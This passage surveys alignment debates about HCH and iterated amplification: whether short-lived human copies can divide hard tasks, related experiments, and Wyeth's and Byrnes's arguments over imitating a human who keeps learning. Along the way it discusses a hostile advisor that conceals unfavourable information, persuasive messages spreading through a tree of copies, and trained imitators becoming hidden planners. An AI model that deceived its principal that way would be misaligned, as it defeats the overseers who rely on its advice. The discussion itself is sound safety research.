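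These results don't require any copy to understand the program. Suppose the program checks contracts for errors. The copy at step five million sees a symbol, a rule and two pointers. It can't tell that there is a contract, let alone whether the program is reading it correctly. Zhu's FAQ compares people in strong HCH to ants in a colony, because they carry out the work of a larger system whose knowledge is in the shared memory. The copies' good intentions then give no protection, because they would see the same kinds of symbols whether the program was harmful or harmless. The FAQ lists as an open problem whether people can divide every important task safely without in effect building an AI out of "human transistors". H's judgment can matter only if the steps are large enough for a copy to recognise a bad one.

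### A contract with a definition on page 12

Suppose Hugh's company has borrowed money under a 300-page contract and wants to lease out its warehouse for ten years. It needs to know whether the lender has to agree. The lender does, because page 240 requires its permission for any sale of a building, and page 12 defines "sale" to include any lease longer than five years. Now suppose each copy of Hugh can see only one page and a short message.

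In weak HCH, the contract is too long to fit in one message, so the developers have to give each of 300 copies one page. The copy in charge asks them all, "Does your page require permission for a ten-year lease of the warehouse?" The copy with page 240 says no, because a lease isn't normally a sale. The copy with page 12 also says no, because its page contains only definitions. Both replies are reasonable, but the final answer is wrong because no copy sees both page 240 and the definitions it depends on.

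Weak HCH can get the right answer by asking better questions, but only if somebody expects an ordinary word to have a special meaning. The copy in charge could first have other copies list the definitions on each page. If there are 40 definitions, too many to send out with every page, the copies can check whether each one applies to each page, which takes 12,000 questions. The copy in charge then asks the original question about each page again and attaches the definitions that apply.

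Ought discusses this kind of failure, in which the overall result is wrong even though every copy does its best with what it sees and none makes a visible mistake. It suggests a command that lets other copies inspect the record of the entire tree. One of them might compare the two replies and notice the connection. But Ought suspects that inspecting a large computation in pieces is difficult for the same reasons as the original task.

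Pointers cut the search from thousands of calls to a handful. The copy in charge receives [contract] and asks for clauses about selling or leasing buildings. A second copy finds one on page 240 and asks whether [contract] defines "sale". A third follows the table of contents to page 12 and returns a pointer to the definition. A fourth opens the two passages, which together fill less than a page, and answers that the company needs permission. The second copy still had to suspect that "sale" was worth looking up.

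With an external store, readers no longer have to suspect that a word has a special definition. Copies can go through the contract once and produce a new version in which every defined word has a pointer to its definition. Anyone who opens page 240 then sees that "sale" is a defined word. If copies could overwrite this version, one of them might change the entry for "sale" to suit a different contract and spoil every later answer that relies on it.

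Now suppose Hugh reads the contract himself. At two minutes a page this takes ten hours, and he reaches page 240 about seven and a half hours after page 12. If he remembers the odd definition, he sees at once that it changes the clause, and nobody had to predict that it would matter. He may also forget it, so a careful reader would rely on an external store too, such as a list of definitions. His memory helps more with the next question about the contract, because he already knows where things are. The version with pointers gives the copies much of this advantage. Hugh will also look for strange definitions early in the next contract, whereas new copies will do so only if somebody writes down the advice and they all read it.

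### The costs of persistence

Long episodes provide few training examples. A working year of 2,000 hours contains 8,000 episodes of 15 minutes, 250 episodes of a day, or one episode of a year. The imitator in the 2018 experiments needed thousands of calls to H for each task, and one person would need 8,000 years to supply 8,000 year-long examples. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because a model can learn from each of the thousands of decisions in a one-year record. But those decisions all share one history, so the record contains only one example of what Hugh does in December after that year's spring.

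Memory also multiplies the situations developers have to test. If each question is one of 1,000 possibilities, a one-shot imitator can face only 1,000 situations, but a unit with memory that has received ten questions may have had any of 10³⁰ histories. Christiano already felt unsafe about attacks when there were that many possible questions.

The person also changes. Over several months Hugh may get bored, pick up a colleague's assumptions, or start to care more about finishing than about being right. If developers checked his honesty in January, they can rely on that check less by December, whereas every fresh copy is the same Hugh they checked. If the system that keeps memory were software, they could restore a saved version, but they would lose whatever it had learned since.

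A single bad input can do lasting damage to a unit that keeps its memory. Suppose one input in a thousand misleads a unit for as long as the unit remembers it. Over 1,000 questions, a unit that developers reset after each question gives about one bad answer. A unit that remembers everything has a 63% chance of meeting at least one such input, after which all its answers are bad, so it gives about 368 bad answers on average. This calculation ignores that a person who remembers can sometimes notice an old mistake and correct it.

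Resets don't stop every bad input from spreading. In an example from a forum discussion of HCH, a copy deep in the tree ignores its task and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If the message is persuasive enough, each copy passes it upward, whether or not it is true. A very large tree may produce many such messages, and the most persuasive will travel furthest. Messages could spread faster through shared memory, since any copy might read them. A shared external store brings back some of the danger that resets remove, although developers can inspect a store more easily than a person's mind.

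### The cost of resetting

A fresh copy has to rebuild the context before it can do anything new. If an episode lasts T minutes and reading and writing notes takes c of them, the share left for new work is

(T − c) / T

If c, the time a copy needs to understand the notes, is ten minutes, a 15-minute copy has a third of its time left, while an eight-hour copy has 98%. c tends to grow as a project gets longer. If it reaches 20 minutes, 15-minute copies can't make progress by handing on the full notes, no matter how many copies there are. They need a way to work from only part of the notes.

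Summaries keep c small but lose information. In some current agent systems, a separate program tracks the length of the agent's context. When the context passes a set length, the program pauses the agent, has a language model summarise the agent's memory, and replaces the memory with the summary. If the summary leaves out the definition of "sale", the agent will do no better on page 240 than a fresh copy.

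A system can avoid some of the repetition by saving finished work. Ought suggests storing H's response to each input, so the same input never needs a second call. It also considers keeping each copy's page of work open after the copy replies. Later copies can then improve an answer, and the system marks everything that relied on the old answer as "stale". If the company and the lender amend the definition on page 12, the system can redo the work on page 240 without redoing the work on most other pages. Each copy sees only one page of work and can't judge which page most needs attention, so Ought leaves that choice to a separate algorithm.

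## Can many short-lived copies do the work of one person who learns for years?

A student who knows only arithmetic might understand general relativity ten years later, because each course builds on what the student remembers from the last. Copies of Hugh who last one day have only notes to build on. Christiano thinks enough of these copies could probably reach the same understanding. Yudkowsky and others doubt it, and much of the argument has been about a few test cases.

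### Inventing a method that no copy understands

Yudkowsky's test case, in the exchange that MIRI published, is Hessian-free optimisation, which trains a neural network using the curvature of its error without writing out the full table of curvatures, called the Hessian. For a network with a million adjustable numbers, that table has a trillion entries. The method instead finds how the error's slope changes in one chosen direction at a time, for instance by comparing the slopes at two nearby points.

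In Yudkowsky's version, each copy runs for at most one day in total, starting with arithmetic and able to understand algebra by the evening. He asks how such copies could ever invent Hessian-free optimisation. He chose this example because, although people can picture a second derivative as acceleration, he knew of no metaphor that would let someone without calculus use the method in an engineering design. Even if a good one existed, he thought someone who didn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to come up with it.

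The copies could succeed by running an AI program one symbol at a time and letting the program invent the method. Yudkowsky compares a copy doing this to an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine. He calls the arrangement a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who speaks only English but produces Chinese replies by following written rules. In Yudkowsky's view, the room as a whole can understand Chinese, but the man inside still can't use it to order the food he likes. The copies' good intentions are similarly useless, because even if the copies were free to break the rules, they wouldn't know when to do so.

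Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole, and again relied on keeping harmful optimisation out of the system. He also agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he didn't see this as a strong objection because he expected even people with only a short time to eventually converge on good enough answers.

Yudkowsky illustrated his doubt with a neural network that plays Go and chooses somewhat better moves the longer it runs. One could train a second network to jump to the state that the first reaches after 100 steps, then continue from there. But if the first network stops improving after a while, the pair will stop improving too, because they have no outside source of information about which moves are better. The same would happen to Hugh if his one-day pieces stopped making progress.

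Yudkowsky's objection depends heavily on the one-day limit. He believed that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos "could do nice things", though he saw other ways it might go wrong. He understood that the limit existed because developers couldn't collect enough training examples if each took a month. He also understood that the first imitators would be less able than an average person, and he wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel.

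There is some room between understanding the whole method and blindly copying symbols. A copy who knows algebra can work out that

((x + h)² − x²) / h = 2x + h

and see that the result approaches 2x as h shrinks. That copy has understood one derivative. Another copy can take the rule on trust and use it to find where a curve is flat, knowing what a slope is and why a flat point is useful. Neither copy knows calculus, but neither is in the position of the dog. The dispute is about whether a chain of such partial understandings can lead to a new method, and whether anyone in the chain would notice if it led somewhere harmful. Christiano called it a disagreement about whether thinking can be decomposed, and wanted to settle it by experiment on simple tasks about which he and Yudkowsky had different intuitions.

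### A textbook by people who never learned calculus

Christiano posed a similar problem in 2016. Copies of a person who has never seen calculus, each working for a day, have to write a very good textbook on general relativity. The natural approaches all need at least one copy to understand relativity, but it may be impossible to teach this person relativity in a day. If so, the knowledge would have to be spread across many copies. Christiano wrote that it "sounds like a hard problem" for those copies to work together to write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly.

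Two years later, in the comments on Christiano's post about HCH, cousin_it asked how far the fixed-size tree mentioned earlier could get. That tree has ten levels and ten queries per person, and its 1,111,111,111 one-day copies do about three million years of work. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to go from no calculus to general relativity, at least if the copies could use pointers to longer material. He added that the answer depended on the human and was hard to know, and that most people were less optimistic.

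cousin_it replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked Christiano to describe a typical day for a person at each level of the tree. Nobody in the thread did.

### What the total leaves out

A student who takes ten years, at 250 working days a year, needs 2,500 days. The tree has more than 400,000 times as many, so it isn't short of labour. But a billion of the copies, or 90%, are at the bottom level and can't ask for help. Each has to answer its question using only the message it receives and what Hugh knew at the start. The copy at the top learns about the other 1.1 billion days of work only through ten answers. At half an hour each, reading and considering them would take five hours of its day.

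If each copy asks its ten questions one at a time, it can use what it learned from one answer in the next question. Notes can then accumulate for as long as the tree runs, and the last copies can build on more than a billion days of earlier work. But each new copy starts with Hugh's original level of skill.

If Hugh needs twelve hours to understand an idea from the best available explanation, a copy that runs for one day will never understand it, and making the tree ten times larger doesn't help unless the extra copies find a shorter explanation. They might, since people have spent far less than three million years improving calculus textbooks. But part of the twelve hours may be practice, which a better textbook can't remove. Yudkowsky noted that such a system has to produce textbooks its members can read in a day, and that a rule against illustrations would make this harder.

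Pointers let a copy work on a sentence without first learning the whole subject. Given the sentence "a freely falling object follows a geodesic", a copy can open "geodesic" and read that it is the straightest possible path through curved spacetime, then open "spacetime" if that is unclear. If every entry relied on three others and the chain were ten levels deep, counting the first entry, there could be as many as 29,524 entries, which would take about 490 hours to read at one a minute. Many entries would overlap, but the copy would still have to take most of them on trust. It could probably check that a sentence uses its terms consistently, but deciding which sentence a confused student needs next seems harder to do this way.

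Starting with a better-educated Hugh works for any subject he has already mastered. If developers choose a physicist who has spent years on relativity, every copy will begin the day knowing it. But this doesn't help with a new subject that would take the physicist several more years to learn, which is the case Yudkowsky's example represents.

### Is HCH the same as a person thinking for a long time?

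Christiano has explained what HCH is for using the idea of a person with plenty of time to think. In a forum discussion of alignment proposals, one participant saw no reason to expect HCH to give the same benefits as a human thinking for a long time, and asked where that idea came from.

Another participant answered with the example of choosing where to buy a house. A buyer could compare hundreds of cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, on dozens of features such as safety, price and things to do. One person with enough time could check everything, and so could many clones, each checking one feature of one neighbourhood. Other clones would combine these reports into a judgment of each neighbourhood, then run a knockout tournament between neighbourhoods and report the winner to the clone at the top.

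Checking 24 features in 30 neighbourhoods in each of 200 cities takes 144,000 checks, which at an hour each would take one person 72 working years. The checks suit a tree because hardly any depends on another. The person who checks parks in one city doesn't need to know about crime in a different one. In the relativity case, almost every chapter depends on earlier ones, and part of what carries over from one to the next is a way of thinking. The questioner replied that the example assumed that problems divide.

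The participants ended up with a weaker claim. One said that HCH resembles a human thinking for a long time only "if all goes well", and that nobody knew whether it would. Another said the comparison was mostly an aid to intuition. IDA needs a large team of non-experts to be about as capable as an expert, however the team achieves this. The person who had asked found this clearer, because the comparison to long thinking suggests that the two processes have a similar structure, which they don't.

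The weaker claim is easier to satisfy, since the team may find a method that no single person would use. But a team that becomes expert by an unfamiliar route needs a separate argument for its safety, because the usual assumption that a good person who thinks for a long time remains good doesn't cover it. One participant pointed out that even a real person might not remain good if they somehow lived for 10,000 years.

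### Ramanujan's intuition

The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan is famous for results that seemed to come to him without any reasoning. In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Alex Zhu asked whether a tree of people could match an AI that proves theorems as Ramanujan did. Christiano's standard of ascription universality requires the tree to know whatever such an AI knows. Zhu thought that explicit verbal steps were enough to check Ramanujan's results, as later mathematicians have done with most of them. He saw no reason to think that such steps could reproduce the intuitions behind the results.

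A commenter argued that the flashes of insight are exaggerated. In one well-known story, Ramanujan heard a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The house numbers to the left of house h add up to the same total as those to its right. He said he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction, a number written as a chain of fractions inside fractions.

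The steps are short enough to write down. The two sums are equal when h² = n(n + 1)/2. If x = 2n + 1 and y = 2h, this becomes

x² − 2y² = 1

which is a case of Pell's equation. The solutions come from the continued fraction for the square root of 2, whose successive approximations include 3/2, 17/12, 99/70 and 577/408. The last of these gives x = 577 and y = 408, so the street has 288 houses and the house is number 204.

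The commenter thought an experienced mathematician could see the link to Pell's equation within a minute and would then think of continued fractions almost immediately. Similarly, when Ramanujan heard the taxi number 1729, he already knew that it is the smallest number that is a sum of two cubes in two ways (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³). He had written this down before he came to Cambridge, according to Bruce Berndt, who has proved the theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks.

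This makes the intuition less mysterious, but not easy for one-day copies to reproduce. The commenter attributes the speed to hundreds or thousands of hours spent on one area of mathematics. A copy of someone who has put in those hours benefits from them, but a copy of someone else would have little reason to think of Pell's equation without being told, even though it could follow the derivation above in a few minutes. The tree could have each copy try a different known equation. That may work for a street puzzle, where one equation is enough, but a search for ten such ideas in the right order would be far larger.

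Another commenter guessed that the tree would have to take the theorem-proving AI apart, learn why its methods work, and then reason in the same way, which could take a great deal of computation. Christiano had assumed that if a computation takes N steps, the tree needs only some fixed multiple of N to understand it. If the multiple is 100, the tree needs 100 million steps to understand a computation of a million steps. If the number of steps grows as the square of N, the tree needs a trillion. The commenter thought growth that fast or faster was easily possible, because the tree might have to develop new theory to explain a method that works for obscure reasons. A third commenter suggested that for some purposes the tree could reject any computation it can't understand within a set number of steps. This is safer, but it gives up the results Zhu was asking about.

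### What companies suggest

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks companies already provide plenty of evidence about dividing mental work, since they do it every day. In his view, anyone who has done mental work at a company with more than a dozen people has seen that humans are bad at dividing it. He accepts that some problems divide well, such as those of an assembly line or a competitive market with interchangeable products. But an alignment method based on division has to divide nearly every problem it is used on, and then every subproblem. One subproblem that people can't divide without missing something crucial may spoil the result.

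One reader replied that groups obviously accomplish things individuals can't. Among companies backed by the investor Y Combinator, the reader said, sale value rises roughly in line with the number of employees, and almost all those that sold for over $100 million had more than 100 people. Wentworth answered that success often causes hiring, rather than the reverse, and that Instagram had about 13 employees when Facebook bought it for a billion dollars. He also said the comparison missed the point. A hundred people can do more in a month than one person can, but the question is whether they could do as much if none of them was allowed to do a large part of the job.

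This is a fair reading of what HCH requires. An employee at an ordinary company who stays for three years carries context from one task to the next, so the company's success isn't evidence that one-day workers could do the same work.

A third participant offered what he called a crackpot model, based on a handful of mostly programming projects. The speed of a team grows with the square root of its size, so 100 people work only ten times as fast as one. Applied to cousin_it's tree, the model gives

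√1,111,111,111 ≈ 33,333

days of one person's work, or about 91 years. That would still be ample time to learn relativity. The projects had at most about 100 people, though, and their members could remember what they did the day before. So the poor returns of large teams don't by themselves defeat HCH, while the loss of memory might.

Wei Dai objected that a tree of copies, unlike a company, has no conflicts of interest. The economic theories that explain why firms are inefficient mostly assume that people want different things. Without that assumption, he said, most of the inefficiency in the models disappears. In theory the tree also has unlimited free labour, so it could use as many coordinators as it needed. He was sceptical of HCH for other reasons, but wanted to know why shared values and free labour wouldn't solve the problems of real organisations.

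Wentworth answered that a major limit is credit assignment, which means working out which part of an organisation caused a result. People need this information even if they all share a goal. He had worked at startups of about 20 people, and although most of them weren't trying to take undeserved credit, they still had plenty of coordination problems.

Another participant supported him with a story from a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The housemates spent hours each week negotiating what each could do, until they agreed that anyone could do anything if they paid the house a dollar per "microcovid", a one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease. The negotiations then almost stopped. The housemates had trusted each other to be honest from the beginning, so the price helped by conveying information about costs. Wei Dai accepted the example, but said that conflicting interests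 would have made matters worse, and that resource-intensive ways of finding out costs may be practical in a tree.

If the top copy in cousin_it's tree learns that the final answer is wrong, it could look through the ten answers it received for a bad one, then have the copy that wrote it do the same, and so on down. Reaching the bottom takes only 90 checks. But at each check a copy must recognise a bad answer, and an answer may be bad only in combination with others, as with the pages of Hugh's loan contract. Wentworth thought that designing a tree to handle such problems was about as hard as alignment itself, and that the tree would have to do the designing.

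Even if his argument is right, a subproblem that people can't divide blocks the tree only if it takes longer than an episode, since otherwise one copy can solve it whole. Many such subproblems fit within a one-day episode, but the developers would still have to know in advance that no important one takes a week.

### Relay programming

Ought's experiments with people put strict limits on what each person could see or do. In relay programming, team members take turns working on a hard programming puzzle for ten minutes each, and they can pass on only what they write down.

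In one puzzle that the game's proposer suggested, the task is to find the smallest cube whose digits can be arranged into exactly five cubes, counting itself. For example, the digits of 41,063,625, the cube of 345, can be arranged into exactly three cubes, counting itself. The proposer didn't know how to solve the puzzle but was 75% confident of managing it in five hours. For a relay team, that is 30 ten-minute turns if nobody loses any time, or 50 if each player spends four minutes reading the notes.

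The groups didn't find the problems easy. One person who helped run the experiment said it was unclear whether this was because of the problems, the teams or the software, and thought the experiment showed little about the larger question. It did suggest some practical lessons. New players who opened a long document didn't know where to look, so each player needed a way to show the next one only the relevant part. It also helped to decide, before anyone started on a part of a plan, what that part should produce.

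Some players spent their whole turn cleaning up the notes and setting out the next steps. A reader wondered whether teams could solve more problems if, every few turns, a player only made the notes quicker to read. The relativity example rests on the same hope, because the tree succeeds only if its explanations become short enough.

The puzzle about cubes also shows why such results are hard to interpret. A short solution is to sort the digits of each cube, so that all rearrangements get the same label, and look for a label that exactly five cubes share. A player who thinks of this can probably write the program in one turn, while a player who doesn't may have nothing useful to pass on. A team can therefore succeed because one member has the right idea, without any knowledge building up between turns. Identical copies of one person would be less likely to succeed this way than a team of different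 people.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

Christiano had suggested studying how people with little time can evaluate an expert's argument, a related problem that might be easier. He thought it involved most of the same difficulties, because a group that can judge arguments can build them together much more easily. Ought (2020) tested a small version of this with Roger Ebert's film reviews.

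An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, using subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations as rebuttals. Each judge saw a single step, such as one subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. At least four judges looked at each step, and the system accepted the main claim only if every step passed. The experiment restricted what judges could see, so it didn't directly test a short working life.

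Ought analysed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, using 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. For the other versions, Ought chose the passing mark after seeing the data, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true:

| What the judges had | True claims accepted (of 24) | False claims accepted (of 25) | Accuracy |
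|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 | 0 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 | 2 | 65% |
| The claim divided into subclaims with quotations | 10 | 1 | 69% |

Rejecting everything would have given an accuracy of 51%. The two versions with evidence did better, but the results don't show that dividing the argument into subclaims improved on giving the quotations alone. Ought also found that judges disagreed widely about the same step, so the outcome depended heavily on how it combined their estimates. With two other settings it reported, accuracy for divided arguments fell to 59% and 55%.

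The mistakes are more informative than the totals. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotations, which included "rich kids" and "slumming brats", seemed to fit. The full review makes clear that the characters are immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but no short quotation was enough to show this. Another false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. He was glad that the film had spread, but because of its artistic treatment of history. The judges missed the difference, and the second expert couldn't point it out because a quotation can't show that something is missing from the review.

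True claims failed for a similar reason. In one review, a paragraph describes the small cruelties a woman called Ruth suffers in a film. The paragraph as a whole conveys that the film is good, but no sentence in it states this directly.

Ought concluded that judges who see one step at a time can tell some good arguments from bad ones, but that the method was still brittle. It expected larger trees, clearer instructions and rebuttals in the experts' own words to help, and hoped eventually to use arguments five levels deep on whole collections of books. That would probably require much more reliable judging. The divided arguments had 4.2 steps on average, and 42% of the true ones passed. If steps fail independently, each sound step passed about 81% of the time. An argument five levels deep with the same branching has about 150 steps, and would almost never pass at that rate. The judges would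 have to pass each sound step 99.4% of the time just to accept 42% of true claims. Smaller steps should be easier to judge, and a system could accept arguments without requiring every step to pass, but Ought hadn't yet tested either remedy.

### Programming in small pieces

A later study looked at work that people had already divided well. In *A controlled experiment on the impact of microtasking on programming*, Aghayi and LaToza (2022) had 28 developers build part of an online shopping application in sessions of about four hours. Fourteen worked alone in the usual way. The others worked in two groups of seven, and each person did a series of small tasks, such as writing and testing one behaviour of one function, that didn't require understanding the rest of the program.

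A developer working alone completed an average of 5.3 of the 39 required behaviours. A group of seven completed 29.5, or about 4.2 per person. Dividing the work reduced each person's output by about a fifth, but the group finished far more in the same time. Reviewers who didn't know how the code had been written rated the groups' code slightly higher, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

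The groups also made their first contribution sooner, after 44 minutes instead of 164. But that contribution averaged only seven lines of code, compared with 51 for a developer working alone, so much of the difference comes from the size of the task. The groups also wasted some work. Only 54% of the code submitted in small tasks was still there at the end, because others had edited or deleted the rest, and group members rejected about 40% of the contributions they reviewed.

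This is better evidence for divided work than the relay game, but the developers kept their memories throughout the session. The unfamiliar system confused them at first, and they learned to use it as they worked. One-day copies could also learn this way, but ten-minute copies could not.

The experiment also started after somebody had done the hardest part of the division, which was designing the program and describing each function. Aghayi and LaToza didn't measure that effort. In an industrial project they cite, two people spent two weeks (four person-weeks) analysing the requirements and preparing the design, and six others then worked from it for four weeks (24 person-weeks). The six could work on small pieces because the first two had learned how the pieces fitted together.

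## Can a model be trained to imitate a human who goes on learning?

If some subjects take longer to learn than an episode lasts, developers could lengthen the episode and train a model to imitate a Hugh who keeps his memory for months. The model would then have to reproduce how each question changes Hugh's state as well as how he answers, whereas a model of Hugh as he is today only has to reproduce his answers from one state. A simulated month of study would have to improve the model as much as a real month would improve Hugh.

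In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that a model can learn by imitation to keep learning as a human does. He thinks language models are good at imitating a man called Joe, both as he is today and as he would be after a month of studying introductory category theory, a branch of mathematics that many people have written about. But he doesn't think they can imitate how Joe changes during that month, at least not in a way that would carry over to someone who spends years building a field that is absent from the training data.

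Researchers call the missing ability continual learning. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines it as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence and notes that most current AI systems don't have it by default.

### Wyeth's two proposals

The alignment researcher Cole Wyeth has made two proposals that depend on good imitation of people. He considers HCH and other forms of IDA "highly unstable", but his first proposal, Adversarially Robust Augmentation and Distillation (ARAD), keeps their alternation between adding ability and distilling the result:

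1. A person, the "principal", works with an advisor, an AI that is slightly smarter than the principal.
2. The principal follows a strict protocol for deciding which advice to use. The protocol should guarantee that the advice does no harm on average, even if the advisor is hostile.
3. A model learns by imitation to act as the principal and advisor did together. It becomes the next principal and gets a slightly smarter advisor.

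In IDA, the extra ability comes from many copies working together, while in ARAD it comes from whatever training method produces the advisors. The developers limit that method so that each advisor is only a little smarter than its principal.

Wyeth illustrates the protocol with a gamble. The principal can take $6, or can draw one of ten coded numbers at random and win $10 if a particular digit of the decoded number is 1. Each number has an even chance of winning, so without advice the gamble is worth $5. If the advisor decodes seven of the numbers and all seven win, the gamble is worth at least $7 and the principal should take it. If the advisor decodes only five, and all five win, the principal should be suspicious. The advisor may have decoded all ten and kept quiet about five losing numbers, in which case the gamble is still worth only $5. But if the principal can show that the other five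 use a code too hard for the advisor to break, the advisor can't have chosen which to reveal. Those five still have even chances, and the gamble is worth

0.5 × $10 + 0.5 × $5 = $7.50

Most of the mathematics for a real protocol has not been done. Wyeth estimated a 25% chance of catastrophic failure even if the developers did everything right, and he later added a note doubting that the plan was workable. One reason is that a language model can do a huge amount of calculation during training and store the results. The principal then can't tell which codes are too hard for it, so the argument for taking the second gamble fails.

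Wyeth's second proposal has no advisor and treats alignment as an indirect form of mind uploading. He expects that a running copy of someone's brain would care at least a little about the original person. Since nobody can scan a brain in enough detail, he would train a model to predict one person's actions until it works like a copy of that person. The developers could then make it more useful by running it faster, and it could write software tools for itself. His example is speeding up his own alignment research a hundredfold.

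The imitation might go wrong because, as Yudkowsky argues, predicting someone takes more ability than being them. A simulation of Hugh only has to produce one thing he might plausibly do. But trainers can score a prediction fairly only if the model gives a probability for what Hugh actually did, which usually requires it to consider everything else he might have done. Training could therefore produce a planner that is smarter than Hugh and only acts like him. Wyeth proposes making Hugh easier to predict. If he always did the same thing in the same circumstances, simulating him and predicting him would be equally hard, and the smarter planner would have no advantage.

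Wyeth would give the model recordings of Hugh's brain activity along with his circumstances. A model with up-to-date recordings might read off a decision Hugh had already made, so the trainers would gradually supply older and older ones, and the model would have to work out more of his thinking. Wyeth would also train the model from scratch, because a large language model might start out much smarter than Hugh.

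Wyeth thinks the biggest obstacle is ensuring that the model has to predict only the human and not the outside world. If Hugh is about to open an email from his bank, what he does next depends on its contents. A model that can't see the email has to predict the bank as well as Hugh, and doing that well requires a broad understanding of the world that Hugh may not have. To prevent this, the developers would have to record everything that reaches him, which requires a very carefully constructed environment. Wyeth isn't sure how difficult that would be. It may be manageable for an hour at a desk, but someone who learns for a year also talks to colleagues, reads books and has experiences at home that change how he thinks.

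### A snapshot and a process

Byrnes raised his objection to imitating learners in the comments on ARAD. Wyeth replied that humans learn, so a sufficiently good imitation of a human should learn too. Byrnes answered that, by the same reasoning, a sufficiently good imitation of AlphaZero should learn. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess, improves by playing itself millions of times. Wyeth said that AlphaZero could easily be distilled. Byrnes agreed that it is easy to distil a snapshot of AlphaZero, but said it is hard to distil the process by which it improves.

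Byrnes then proposed a test. Researchers would train AlphaZero on chess from scratch until it reached an Elo rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, and train an ordinary neural network on records of that whole improvement. They would then freeze the network's weights, let it continue the process by itself, and see whether it could reach 3500, as AlphaZero would with more training. A player with a 1,000-point advantage would expect to score about 99.7%, so the network would have to become far better than anything in its training data.

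Byrnes felt strongly that it could not, and Wyeth at first called the claim "certainly false". Byrnes then asked why Wyeth expected imitation to work for a scientist who spends months on a new field, since that seemed to him the same kind of problem. Wyeth said he had thought the question was about existing systems. He thought a future imitator could pass the chess test if it could use the same game simulator and play about as many games as AlphaZero would. It wouldn't have to copy AlphaZero's search or training procedure.

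Another commenter, gwern, described how a language model might do something similar. The model could write out a Go position as a few hundred symbols, with an estimate of how good each move is. It could then write out the positions that follow from its 14 best moves, and from the 14 best replies to each, and use them to correct its first estimates. Training on the corrected estimates would improve its next ones. Byrnes mostly agreed that this could work, but said it missed his point, because the model would improve by training on the results of its own search rather than by imitating a record of someone else's improvement.

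In IDA's terms, gwern's model amplifies itself by searching and then distils the result. So IDA may not need an imitator that can learn for a year, if the rounds of training do that learning instead. But adding a separate learning process makes it harder to show that the system is safe. Cohen and Hutter argue that imitators are probably safe, but they assume that imitation is the model's only training. Byrnes gives the example of an agent that learns Pac-Man from people who were always nice to the ghosts. If developers then train it to maximise its score, it will soon stop being nice. IDA's designers have to show that each round preserves Hugh's intentions, and can't rely only on the first model being an imitation.

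Wyeth wanted to avoid that problem by using imitation throughout. In his version, the developers train the model only to match what the human does, including how the human changes. When the model runs, it simulates the human's learning. It might do this by changing its own weights according to a rule it learned in training, or by keeping the changes in its activations, the temporary numbers a network computes as it runs. He conceded that the developers would first need a very good continual-learning algorithm.

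Byrnes restated this as a search. Suppose the developers have a large family of learning algorithms that they know includes human learning. They could search it for the algorithm that matches Joe's behaviour, which would give them a model that learns as Joe does. Wyeth accepted this description. Byrnes then asked why they would need the rest of ARAD, since a million copies of Joe running at 100 times normal speed could work on alignment themselves. Wyeth answered that a copy might not stay faithful for 1,000 years of its own time, which would take ten years at that speed. He added that the copies would be expensive compared with other AI systems, and that at some point he wanted a way to go beyond human ability.

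This narrowed the disagreement to whether anyone can find or build such a family. Byrnes expects that doing so would require reverse-engineering the brain, because a general search would take too much computation. He says even ambitious searches for learning algorithms have covered only about 100 bits of possibilities. That is about 10³⁰ algorithms, but a typical program for training a model contains far more than 100 bits of information.

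### Can a frozen model learn from what it reads?

A language model's weights usually don't change while people use it, so during a conversation it can learn only from its context. Byrnes proposes a test of how much a model can learn this way. Developers would remove linear algebra, and everything derived from it, from the training data. They would then give the trained model linear algebra textbooks in its context and ask it hard questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model would fail.

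His reason is that a model produces each piece of a word by running its whole context through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on the layers below it. To understand eigenvectors, the model first has to understand matrix multiplication, and before that, matrices. If a chain of new ideas needs more steps than the layers allow, the model can't reach the end in one pass. He thinks writing notes doesn't help, because on the next pass they are just more unfamiliar text. A student's brain, by contrast, changes over a few weeks, and sentences that meant nothing at first come to make sense.

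One commenter thought notes could do more than this. A model that works out what a matrix is could write an explanation that its early layers can process quickly on later passes, leaving the remaining layers free for the next idea. The model also stores some of its internal processing of earlier text, which could serve the same purpose as changed weights. The commenter admitted that current models are bad at this, but thought reinforcement learning might teach them. A third participant found Byrnes's argument convincing for existing designs, but wondered whether it would still hold if the first layer received the last layer's output for the previous word. Nobody in the discussion had tested these ideas experimentally.

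The model in this experiment can learn less than the one-day copies of Hugh who have to write about relativity, because a copy goes on learning until the evening, while the model starts each pass with the same weights. So Byrnes's argument is strong against a plan in which one frozen model does a year's work from its notes. It is weaker against IDA, because IDA's trainers update X after every round. The team could work out an idea slowly in one round, and training could then put it into X's weights before the next.

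Byrnes doesn't expect that to work either, at least with language models. He believes a closed group of them can't come up with useful new concepts and train those concepts into their own weights. When a commenter cited a recent system that seemed to make progress in mathematics this way, Byrnes pointed out that it used Lean, a program that checks proofs. IDA has no outside check of that kind for most of the questions it is meant to answer. Wyeth leans slightly toward the opposite view. He thinks retraining a model from time to time on its own reasoning may be enough, with slightly cleverer methods than today's.

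Retraining may also become faster. Another commenter pointed to work that the company Sakana published in February 2026, in which a network reads a document and immediately produces a small adjustment to a language model's weights. Byrnes replied that this wasn't what he meant by "real" continual learning, which includes finding new ways to think about a subject as well as absorbing information somebody already has.

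### What algorithm distillation shows

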